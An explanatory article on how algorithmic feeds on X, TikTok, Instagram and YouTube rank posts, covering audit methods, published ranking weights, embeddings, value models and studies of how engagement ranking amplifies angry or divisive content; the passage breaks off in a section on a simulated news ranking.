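# Algorithmic feeds and the spectacle: how recommender systems shape what people see, like and share

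## What is an algorithmic feed, and how is its influence studied?

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. On Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), software called a recommender system puts together most of that stream for each user. It selects and orders items by predicting how the user will respond to them. An algorithmic feed is one that a recommender system fills. Researchers usually compare it with a chronological feed, which contains only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

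Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe one of China's largest short-video apps, which has more than 400 million daily users and a "For You" feed similar to TikTok's. When the user opens the app, a full-screen video starts to play. It repeats until the user swipes to the next one. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, receives about 400 videos and watches 120 of them for five seconds or more. At that pace, a user receives about 37 videos in ten minutes and leaves about 26 of them within five seconds. The server sends videos in batches of 10 to 20, so it assembles a new batch two to four times in those ten minutes.

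Suppose the user lets a cooking video run twice, likes it, sends a football clip to a friend and swipes past a news report after two seconds. The app records all of this. Platforms call these recorded responses to a post engagement, which includes watching, liking, commenting, sharing and following. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, platforms rely on engagement because they have no good way to measure what one recommendation contributes to the things a company may want, such as advertising revenue or users who keep coming back. Engagement can be measured for every post within seconds. The full-screen design makes the record more complete, because the user has to consider each video at least briefly before swiping. Someone who never presses a button still supplies about 37 observations in ten minutes, which the recommender system uses in a scoring formula to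 rank what comes next.

### From friends' posts to recommended posts

Ranked feeds are older than TikTok, though Facebook went back and forth on using them. Its News Feed began in 2006 with software selecting friends' most interesting activity, but by early 2009 the company had turned it into a real-time stream, as Adweek reported in *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009). According to a chronology in HuffPost, Facebook made a ranked feed the default that October, and some users protested. Two years later, the company began to place top stories above recent ones. Tonkelowitz (2011), in *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit*, defended the change on Facebook's behalf by comparing the feed to a newspaper, whose readers want the front page first after a week away.

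Twitter introduced ranked tweets at the top of the timeline in February 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that they were optional at first, but that Twitter would soon switch them on for everyone who did not opt out. Transport for London, which used Twitter for live travel alerts, cut back its minor alerts because followers would now see some posts out of sequence. Instagram announced its own ranking a month later in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), saying that people missed 70 percent of their feeds on average. It promised that all the posts would still be there, only in a different order.

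Feeds have since expanded beyond the accounts a user follows. The 2016 ranking reordered posts from those accounts. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, drew on videos from across the platform, whether or not the viewer followed their creators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. YouTube's version, Shorts, is nearly identical.

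In November 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that Meta does not hold a monopoly. Using data from January 2025, the court found that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. In two years these shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Most of the time no longer spent on friends' content now goes to short videos from strangers. On TikTok, users spend more than 70% of their time in the For You feed.

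The 17% and 7% figures come from Meta's own exhibits. Meta had a reason to stress them, because the less its apps revolved around friends, the more they resembled TikTok and YouTube, and the court would then measure Meta's share in a larger market. The judge accepted the figures after a trial of more than six weeks.

Recommender systems were only part of the court's explanation. Smartphones had moved much of the talk between friends into group chats, and faster mobile data had made video practical anywhere. Longtime users had friend lists full of people they no longer knew well. People also posted less in public, so the platforms had less to show. Instagram staff wrote in an internal document that they were running out of posts from friends and family.

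This change helps explain why a theory from 1967 comes up in discussions of feeds. In *The Society of the Spectacle*, the French writer and filmmaker Guy Debord described a society in which images mediate relations between people, which he called the spectacle. He was writing about the age of television and advertising, but his description seems at first sight to fit an app that people once opened to see their friends and now use mostly to watch strangers.

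### Four ways of studying a feed

Platforms keep most of their code and user records private, so outside researchers have to study what the feeds show. They must separate the software's influence from the user's, which is difficult because what a person sees depends on what they did earlier, and that in turn depends on what the system had already shown them.

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts instead of observing real users, and record what the platform recommends to those accounts. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of accounts in January and February 2025. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The two accounts in a pair differed in one respect, such as whether they appeared to be in Germany or the United States. A pair with no difference showed how far two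 feeds diverge by chance.

Auditing a feed with test accounts gives researchers excellent control, but the accounts' behaviour is artificial and the results can go out of date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues spent roughly nine person-months repeating earlier audits. They found that watching a video had the strongest influence on later recommendations, whereas an audit more than three years earlier had pointed to following an account. Changing the measure of personalisation could also reverse a conclusion. After requesting their accounts' data from TikTok, they found that the recommender system may have disregarded some of the likes and follows, which would bias any comparison based on them.

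Language models have made the artificial accounts less mechanical. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) gave each account a written persona with an age, a home and political views, and used a model to choose whether the persona would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. Each account browsed both the algorithmic and the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure amplification, meaning how much more often a post is seen under one ranking than under a stated baseline. They could also test whether the platform responded to the profile itself by changing only its age, gender or location and keeping the persona the same. Artificial accounts have no opinions, so these audits cannot measure whether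 a feed changes people's views. They show what a platform serves to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how common that pattern is among real people.

In data donation, real users give researchers their own viewing records, which European data protection law entitles them to request from the platform. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) examines 9.2 million video views from 347 TikTok users. The median participant saw 90 videos and spent 27 minutes a day, a pace close to that of the Chinese app. Participants left 55% of the videos before the end, and only about 10% of views came from accounts they already followed.

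Such figures depend a lot on who volunteers. The 100 TikTok users who donated their records for *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery, saw 332 videos a day on average. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their paid advertisements at Americans, but 52% of their participants were in Africa, and 91% were 34 or younger.

Donated records also lack a comparison group, which is a larger difficulty. The participants' average viewing time rose from about 29 minutes on the first day to more than 50 minutes after 120 days of use. Better recommendations may have caused the rise, but so may habit or friends who had joined. The sample also included only people who were still using TikTok, so it missed those who had lost interest and left.

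To establish a cause, someone has to change the feed for some people and leave it unchanged for others. Platforms can do this on a larger scale than any outsider. In the experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed, the Chinese company picked 10% of its registered users at random. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. The researchers' explanation is that the system had underestimated users' appetite for celebrity videos and served more of them once users' responses revealed it.

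No outsider could have run that test, because it changed the ranking on phones for millions of people. But the company chose the intervention and never told the researchers how large the boost was. The paper also omits some basic statistics for confidentiality reasons. The large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election also needed Meta's cooperation. Morosini and colleagues regard platform-run experiments as the best evidence of cause, but such experiments are rare, and the platforms decide whether they happen.

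One way to study a feed without the company's cooperation is to pay people to use a particular feed that the platform already offers. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). This method tests the platform's real ranking as a whole, so it cannot show which part of the ranking produced an effect or how a different ranking would have performed.

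Researchers can test alternative rankings with a browser extension. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had participants install one that intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from Facebook, Reddit or X and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before they appeared on the screen. The final sample of 9,386 people used one of five alternative rankings or the platform's own over six months around the 2024 election. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants saw the ordinary feed on their phones. It also did not change what other people posted, although creators might well post differently if a platform adopted a new ranking for everyone. Neither of these independent experiments included TikTok, Instagram or YouTube.

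### Random assignment and the size of an effect

Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues began, 76% of the participants used X's algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Comparing these two groups would be weak evidence of the feeds' effects, since people who choose a chronological feed may differ from the rest in age, politics or interest in news. Random assignment addresses this problem. A computer randomly decides who gets which feed, so that in a large sample the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If their answers later differ by more than chance would produce, the assigned feed is the likely cause.

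Random assignment does not fully determine what participants see. About 85% of the participants on X reported keeping to their assigned feed most or all of the time. In the Chinese experiment, only 18% of the treatment group received a bedtime video, as did 2% of the control group. Researchers usually compare the groups as assigned, regardless of what participants actually saw. This keeps the comparison fair but tends to understate the feed's effect on people who use it.

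Survey answers come on all sorts of scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The conversion is a division:

effect = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching participants from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved an index of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The reduction of 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues measured in their polarization index would move the same person by about one percentile.

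That index concerns affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Stray and colleagues reported the thermometer results separately from the index, which also includes questions on social distance, and found that their alternative rankings narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States the gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so this reduction is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth.

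## How does the system choose the next post or video?

Large platforms hold far more posts than a computer could examine closely between two swipes, so a recommender system narrows the choice in stages. Eligibility rules remove posts the user should not see, and a fast search retrieves a few hundred candidates from the millions that remain. A slower model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. The system combines those predictions into one score per post, sorts the posts by score and adjusts the list for variety and safety. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the major platforms' systems are far more alike than different.

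X (2026) published the fullest public account of a working pipeline, a technical description released with the code of its For You feed. X carries more text than TikTok or YouTube and relies more on who follows whom, but it uses the same basic stages.

### From millions of posts to a few hundred

When a user opens the For You feed, X's server loads the list of accounts they follow and a record of their recent engagement. Then, to gather candidates, one component fetches recent posts from the followed accounts and another searches for suitable posts by everyone else.

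X next applies its eligibility rules, before scoring any posts. These rules remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted accounts and posts containing words the user has muted. They also remove old posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the code that X released in August, gives the age limit as 48 hours.

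Fetching posts from followed accounts is a simple lookup. To search the rest of the platform, the system uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or a post as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The system compares a user with a post by taking the dot product of their two lists, which means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the results:

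user · post = (u₁ × p₁) + (u₂ × p₂) + … + (uₙ × pₙ)

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first for cooking and the second for football, and a user's embedding is (0.9, 0.2). A baking video at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A match report at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27. The baking video scores higher, so it is more likely to become a candidate.

In a real system nobody labels the dimensions. The software starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until users have high dot products with the posts they engaged with and lower ones with other posts. The idea became prominent through the Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006 with 100 million film ratings from half a million customers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, contestants found that an algorithm could infer hidden qualities of films from the ratings alone.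 With enough ratings, it would in effect rediscover genres.

Netflix then had about 18,000 titles, and the contestants' method would have been far too slow for billions of posts. X now trains one neural network to produce the user's embedding and another for the posts' embeddings, a design called a two-tower model. The server can compute the post embeddings in advance and store them in an index. When the user arrives, the server computes only the user's embedding and looks up the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with it.

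This search can be rough because it only selects candidates, which a later stage ranks. But a post it misses cannot appear in the feed, however high that stage would have scored it.

### Predicting each response

The ranking model then estimates, for each remaining candidate, the probability of every response that the platform counts. The May description from X lists 15, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, following the author and lingering on the post. Four of the 15 are negative: choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

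These estimates come mostly from past behaviour. The model uses patterns in how people with similar histories responded to similar posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Age, location and language help when a user first joins, but they soon add little to the behavioural record.

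The predictions are often wrong for any one person. According to the essay's figures from 2023, users engaged with less than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and with a little over 5% on TikTok. They can still be useful to a platform, because users can simply swipe past a bad guess and small improvements add up over billions of recommendations.

### The value model

The platform then has to decide how much each predicted response is worth. A comment may matter more to it than a like, and a minute of viewing may matter more than either. The formula that settles this is the value model. In its common form it is a weighted sum:

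score = sum over all actions of (weight of action × predicted probability of action) + (weight per second × expected watch time)

Suppose a platform uses the weights below to choose between two clips for the same viewer. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a comment | 5 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Probability of a share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
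| Expected watch time | 0.05 per second | 20 seconds | 14 seconds |
| **Score** | | **1.25** | **1.44** |

Clip A scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.25. Clip B scores 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.44, so the viewer sees clip B first. The viewer would probably watch clip A for longer and is more likely to like it, but clip B's comments and shares outweigh both advantages.

Now suppose the company halves the weights for comments and shares, to 2.5 and 5, while the clips, the viewer and all the predictions stay the same. Clip A's score falls slightly to 1.175 and clip B's falls to 1.09, so clip A comes first. The order changes once the two weights drop below about 65% of their original values.

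A trained model makes the predictions, but people usually set the weights. According to leaked documents cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like in 2018, then cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. Such changes affect which kinds of post spread.

X published its own weights in August 2026, and Antipov lists them:

| Predicted response | Weight |
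|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Following an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
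| Reporting the post | −234 |

The system multiplies each weight in this list by the probability that this particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of likes or reports a post has received. Many users misread the list and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 is 468 times 0.5. X's developers added a correction explaining this the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousandth as likely, the report term would cancel a little under half of the like term.

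The same caution applies to the weight of 20 for copying a link, which is 40 times the weight of a like. If a viewer is 40 times as likely to like a post as to copy its link, the two responses add equally to the score. A creator therefore cannot tell from the list alone which response contributes most to a post's reach.

### Adjusting the list for variety and safety

A feed sorted only by score could be repetitive. If a user often replies to one author, every post by that author will tend to score well. X's ranking model cannot correct this because it scores each candidate post without reference to the others. This keeps scores consistent and lets the server reuse them, but X needs a separate step to add variety.

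X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, but never below a quarter of the original. It also takes 25% off the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. Another component then rearranges the list so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Antipov notes that this slightly reduces the total score.

A last check removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. Some labels only limit a post's reach. For example, a post that X has marked as possible spam may still reach the author's followers, but the system stops recommending it to strangers. Another module places advertisements between the posts and keeps the ads away from sensitive content.

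### New videos, new users and the feedback loop

A newly uploaded video has no record of engagement, and a new user has no history. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. For a new video, the system relies at first on the content, such as the title, description and language. For a new user, it can use location, language and device, and start with popular posts.

The system also has to explore, which means showing some posts whose appeal is uncertain to learn how people respond. Some of those posts will be worse than a safe choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay singles out TikTok for how much it explores.

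X's August code contains an explicit rule of this kind. It can lift a post to around the 15th or 16th position in the feed if the post is less than 24 hours old, has fewer than 1,000 views and comes from an author with no more than 1,000 followers. Some of these settings vary between experimental groups, so the rule does not guarantee every small account an audience.

Exploration matters because a recommender system learns mainly from responses to its own recommendations. This creates a feedback loop in which the system shows posts, records the responses and trains on them to choose the next posts. Users cannot respond to posts they were not shown, so the record contains little evidence of how they would have responded to them.

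Suppose two new clips would each please 5% of viewers, but by chance seven of the first 100 viewers like the first clip and only three of another 100 like the second. A system that ranked purely by these results would keep showing the first clip and drop the second. As more people watched the first clip, its estimate would fall towards 5%, which is still above the second clip's 3%. The second clip's estimate would stay too low unless the system explored, which means sometimes showing clips with lower estimates to gather more data on them.

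Small real differences can grow in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests that a post only 10% more engaging than another might end up with a hundred times the reach, because each round of responses leads to further recommendations. Luo and colleagues use the same feedback loop to explain the bedtime experiment on the Chinese app.

A post's position also distorts the record, because people pay more attention to whatever is near the top. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues, describes how YouTube's engineers corrected for this. They added a small network that estimated how much of a click was due to a video's position, and left that effect out when they ranked new recommendations. The correction does not provide data on how people would respond to videos that were never shown.

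The loop runs faster when the company updates its models more often. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, described a system in *Monolith* (2022), by Liu, Zou and colleagues, that learned continuously from new responses and passed updates to the live recommender within minutes. ByteDance sold Monolith's technology to other businesses and did not publish TikTok's own configuration, so the paper is better evidence of what its engineers could do than of how TikTok's feed works today.

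### How Instagram, TikTok and YouTube differ

In *Instagram Ranking Explained* (2023), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described separate ranking systems for the main feed, Stories, Reels and Explore, each suited to how people use that part of the app.

Stories come from accounts the user follows, so the ranker has a small pool to choose from. It estimates how close the user is to the author and predicts whether the user will open the story, reply to it or skip to the next. The main feed mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from recommended ones. Its ranker mainly predicts whether the user will spend a few seconds on a post, like it, comment on it, share it or tap on the author's profile picture.

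Explore and Reels consist mostly of posts by strangers. Mosseri said the most important predictions for Explore are whether a person will like, save or share a post. For Reels, he said they are whether the person will reshare the video, watch it to the end, like it or visit the page for its soundtrack. The same video can therefore rank high in one part of Instagram and low in another. A finding about Reels may not hold for Stories, even for the same person.

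The number of separate models has grown with the number of purposes. Meta's engineers reported in *Journey to 1000 Models* (2025) that Instagram's recommendations depended on more than 1,000 machine-learning models. Meta has not published a list of weights for them comparable to X's.

TikTok concentrates on one main feed. An internal document that The New York Times obtained for *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021) gave a simplified scoring formula like the value model above. It multiplied the predicted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time, each by its own value, then added the results. The document did not give the values. TikTok publicly groups the inputs to its For You feed into user interactions, information about the content and information about the user, and says that interactions such as time spent watching generally count for more. The audit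 by Mosnar and colleagues is consistent with this.

In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over responsibility for TikTok's recommendation algorithm in the United States. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15% of it, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The joint venture said it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on data from American users, and that Oracle would host it in its US cloud. Retraining on different data can change recommendations even if the code stays the same, so audits of the American feed from before 2026 may not describe how it behaves now.

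YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time in 2012, after ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a two-stage system that many companies have since adopted. One network reduced millions of videos to hundreds, and another ranked those by expected watch time. As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out, the engineers trained their model on which videos people watched, not on thumbs up or down, because people watch far more videos than they rate.

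By 2019 YouTube was predicting several viewer responses to each video. Zhao, Hong and colleagues grouped them into engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. They combined the predictions by weighted multiplication instead of addition, and tuned the weights by hand. YouTube also surveys some viewers about videos they have watched and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. In a survey, viewers can say they regretted a video they watched to the end, which would count as a success if measured by watch time.

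YouTube's home page and its Shorts feed give the system different evidence of what a viewer wants. On the home page the viewer chooses from thumbnails, so clicking one shows some interest and ignoring one may show a lack of it. In Shorts the next video starts by itself, and the system learns from whether the viewer stays or swipes. A strong title can win clicks on the home page, but in Shorts the opening seconds matter more than the title.

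### Recommenders built on language models

Since 2025, the designs behind chatbots have changed parts of this pipeline. Engineers train a large language model to predict the next piece of a text, called a token, from the text before it. A user's history is also a sequence, so they can train a similar model to predict the next video in it.

*PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which YouTube already uses. An ordinary video identifier carries no information about the video. The system replaces it with a semantic ID, a short sequence of codes derived from the video's text, images and sound. Videos with similar content get similar codes, and the training also pushes videos that people often watch together towards similar codes.

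The codes run from general to specific. The first can take 2,048 values, and each later code can take half as many as the one before. The first code might separate cooking from football, and later ones might separate bread from cakes, although nobody assigns those meanings.

The model produces an ID one code at a time. *HASTE* (2026), a research paper on training such systems, gives the probability of a complete four-code ID as a product:

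P(ID | history) = P(code 1 | history) × P(code 2 | history, code 1) × P(code 3 | history, codes 1–2) × P(code 4 | history, codes 1–3)

If the four probabilities were 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability of that ID would be 0.03. The model follows several promising sequences at once and ends with a set of IDs, which the system matches to real videos. Engineers call this generative retrieval. It doesn't need a separate index of video embeddings or a dot product between user and video.

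He and colleagues started with a language model that already had general knowledge and trained it further on about 260 billion tokens. Half the examples came from people's viewing histories, including how much of each video they watched and for how long. The other half linked semantic IDs to titles, descriptions, speech transcripts and similar information. Finally, they trained the model to produce the IDs of videos users had clicked on.

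The model sometimes produced an ID that belonged to no video, but in less than 5% of cases after the last round. Its neural network had about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as YouTube's earlier retrieval model, but took about the same resources to train because it learned from fewer examples. YouTube uses the system to retrieve both long and short videos.

Semantic IDs also help with cold starts. A new video about sourdough can share most of its codes with older bread videos, so even before anyone has watched it, the system can use what it has learned about the older ones. Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also fed semantic IDs into conventional ranking models. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the method, reports that this improved their results for new items.

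X uses the same family of models at a different stage, ranking. Its ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted from the published code of its chatbot Grok. It still outputs probabilities for likes, replies and other responses, which the value model then combines. X wrote in May that it had removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules. That is true of the ranking model's inputs, but in the August code people still set much of the surrounding system by hand, including the value model's weights, the 0.75 multiplier for accounts the user doesn't follow and the boost for small authors.

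The system still relies on engagement. YouTube's model learns from clicks, and He and colleagues weight each click by a reward formula engineers wrote. A language model may identify what a video is about much more accurately, but the company decides which viewer responses count as success.

### What X's published code reveals and leaves out

X has released more of its ranking code than any other large social network, though it took several attempts. Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and it published part of the code in 2023. Musk promised updates, but X never made them to that release, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). The release included some old weights, which counted a reply that drew a response from the post's author as much as 75 retweets, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What Can We Learn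 from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*.

X released a new version in January 2026, this time without the weights, which it said it had withheld for security reasons. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and said nobody could use it for a real audit. In May X added a small trained model that outsiders could run, and in August it added the weights, the filters and the code that trains the full ranking model.

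The August release lets outsiders check specific beliefs about the feed, such as many users' view that a group can bury a post by reporting it together. Antipov explains that comments in the code contradict this. A report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reporting, and it counts for ranking only if that person came across the post in their home feed. Reports from people who followed a link from a group chat should therefore not affect the post's ranking.

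Nobody can reproduce a real feed from the release. X supplied synthetic training data instead of its users' records. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, says the release also omits the live ranking model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and several thresholds for safety labels. In terms of the invented example above, outsiders have the column of weights but not the columns for clip A and clip B. They can see that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but they cannot calculate how likely a given person is to reply to a given post.

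This problem would remain even if X published every line of code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argued about the 2023 release that researchers need the trained models to find out why the system recommended a particular post or which content it tends to amplify. Those models contain patterns from private user records, so a platform can have privacy as well as commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold them.

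Published weights also go out of date. On 20 October 2026, two months after the August release, Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* that Musk had announced two more changes, which would make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies.

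## What does ranking by engagement show people more of?

A feed has limited space, so a ranking that shows some posts to more people must show others to fewer. Researchers identify which posts gain by comparing the ranked feed with a baseline. The clearest comparisons come from Twitter, now X, because its users can also choose a chronological feed. On YouTube and TikTok, researchers have focused on rabbit holes, runs of recommendations that grow narrower or more extreme as the system responds to what the user has just watched.

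### The choice of baseline

Suppose 1,000 people follow an account that posts an angry comment about a local election. The platform's engagement ranking puts the comment among the first ten posts for 100 of them. A chronological feed would have done so for 50, because newer posts would have pushed it down for everyone else. A list of the most-liked posts from the accounts each person follows would have done so for 200. Amplification is a ratio:

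amplification = people who see the post under the ranking ÷ people who see it under the baseline

| Baseline | People who would see the comment | Amplification by the engagement ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 50 | 100 ÷ 50 = 2 |
| Most-liked posts | 200 | 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 |

The engagement ranking shows the comment to twice as many people as a chronological feed would, but half as many as the popularity list. The popularity list ranks the comment high because it has many likes, while the engagement ranking leaves it out for people who are unlikely to respond to it.

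Neither baseline is neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and a popularity list favours posts that have already had a large audience. A claim that a platform "amplifies" anger or extremism therefore means little until the baseline is known.

### Angry and hostile posts on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed and with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Because every participant supplied both feeds, differences between participants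 could not explain differences between the feeds.

The participants then rated the posts, mixed together in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. If a post was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to an opposing group and how it changed their view of each side.

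| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to an opposing group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
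| Wish to see similar posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see similar posts, political posts | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 would move a post from the 50th percentile for anger in the chronological feed to about the 68th. For political posts, the increase of 0.75 would move it to about the 77th. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 rate the posts' content, and the results were similar.

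Readers reported more anger under the engagement ranking, by 0.27 standard deviations, and smaller increases in anxiety and sadness. They also reported slightly more happiness, by 0.12 standard deviations. The result surprised the researchers, who had expected the ranking to leave readers happier and less angry, since a platform would presumably keep a ranking that made people want to return.

Participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking's posts overall, but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues take this as support for the theory that such rankings exploit automatic reactions, which can differ from what people would choose on reflection. But some participants may have said they did not want hostile posts because that seemed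 the respectable answer, and economists often trust behaviour over survey answers for this reason. The study clearly shows that the two measures disagree about political posts, but it is less clear which better represents what a person wants.

The researchers also built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping posts by the other political side and posts that attacked the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell without narrowing the feed in this way.

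These results come from a pool of only about 20 posts per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to choose from. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one may understate the ranking's total effect, because past ranking can influence the chronological feed too. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors may learn to write posts that rank well. X has also replaced the ranking model since 2023, so the effect sizes in the table may no longer apply.

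*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared users' ranked feeds with the accounts they followed. It also found that Twitter amplified emotionally charged and toxic posts, as well as posts by followed accounts from the user's own community.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

A more recent study of X suggests how a feed can come to favour posts that its users dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked participants about their personal values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as caring, tradition and security. They then took all the posts from the accounts each person followed and tested which were more likely to appear in the For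 You feed.

A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the values in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. On average, people's own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that X's ranking amplified. People tended to follow accounts that matched their values, but the ranking slightly favoured posts that matched them less.

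The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), which fits other evidence that X promotes conservative posts. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain part of the mismatch. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. In the code X published in 2023, a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. Someone who replies to argue with a post may therefore be shown more posts like it and argue with those too.

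The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 responses from 149 people, and only 6.8% of them, or about 65, were replies. They call for an experiment to test whether replying to disagreeable posts leads people to see more of them.

### How extreme articles rise in a ranking

The Twitter and X studies compare feeds at one moment, so they cannot show how a ranking changes as people respond to it. To study this, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small artificial news site for *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026).

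They began with a mathematical model. Readers and articles each have one of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. A reader sees ten articles and clicks on one. The probability of a click depends on the article's place in the list and on how often readers with that political position choose articles like it:

P(click on an article) = β^(10 − rank) × preference for its position ÷ the sum of the same product for all ten articles

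The number β measures how much an article's place in the ranking affects its chance of being clicked. If β is 1, place makes no difference. If it is 1.09, an article is 9% more likely to be clicked than it would be one place lower, other things being equal.

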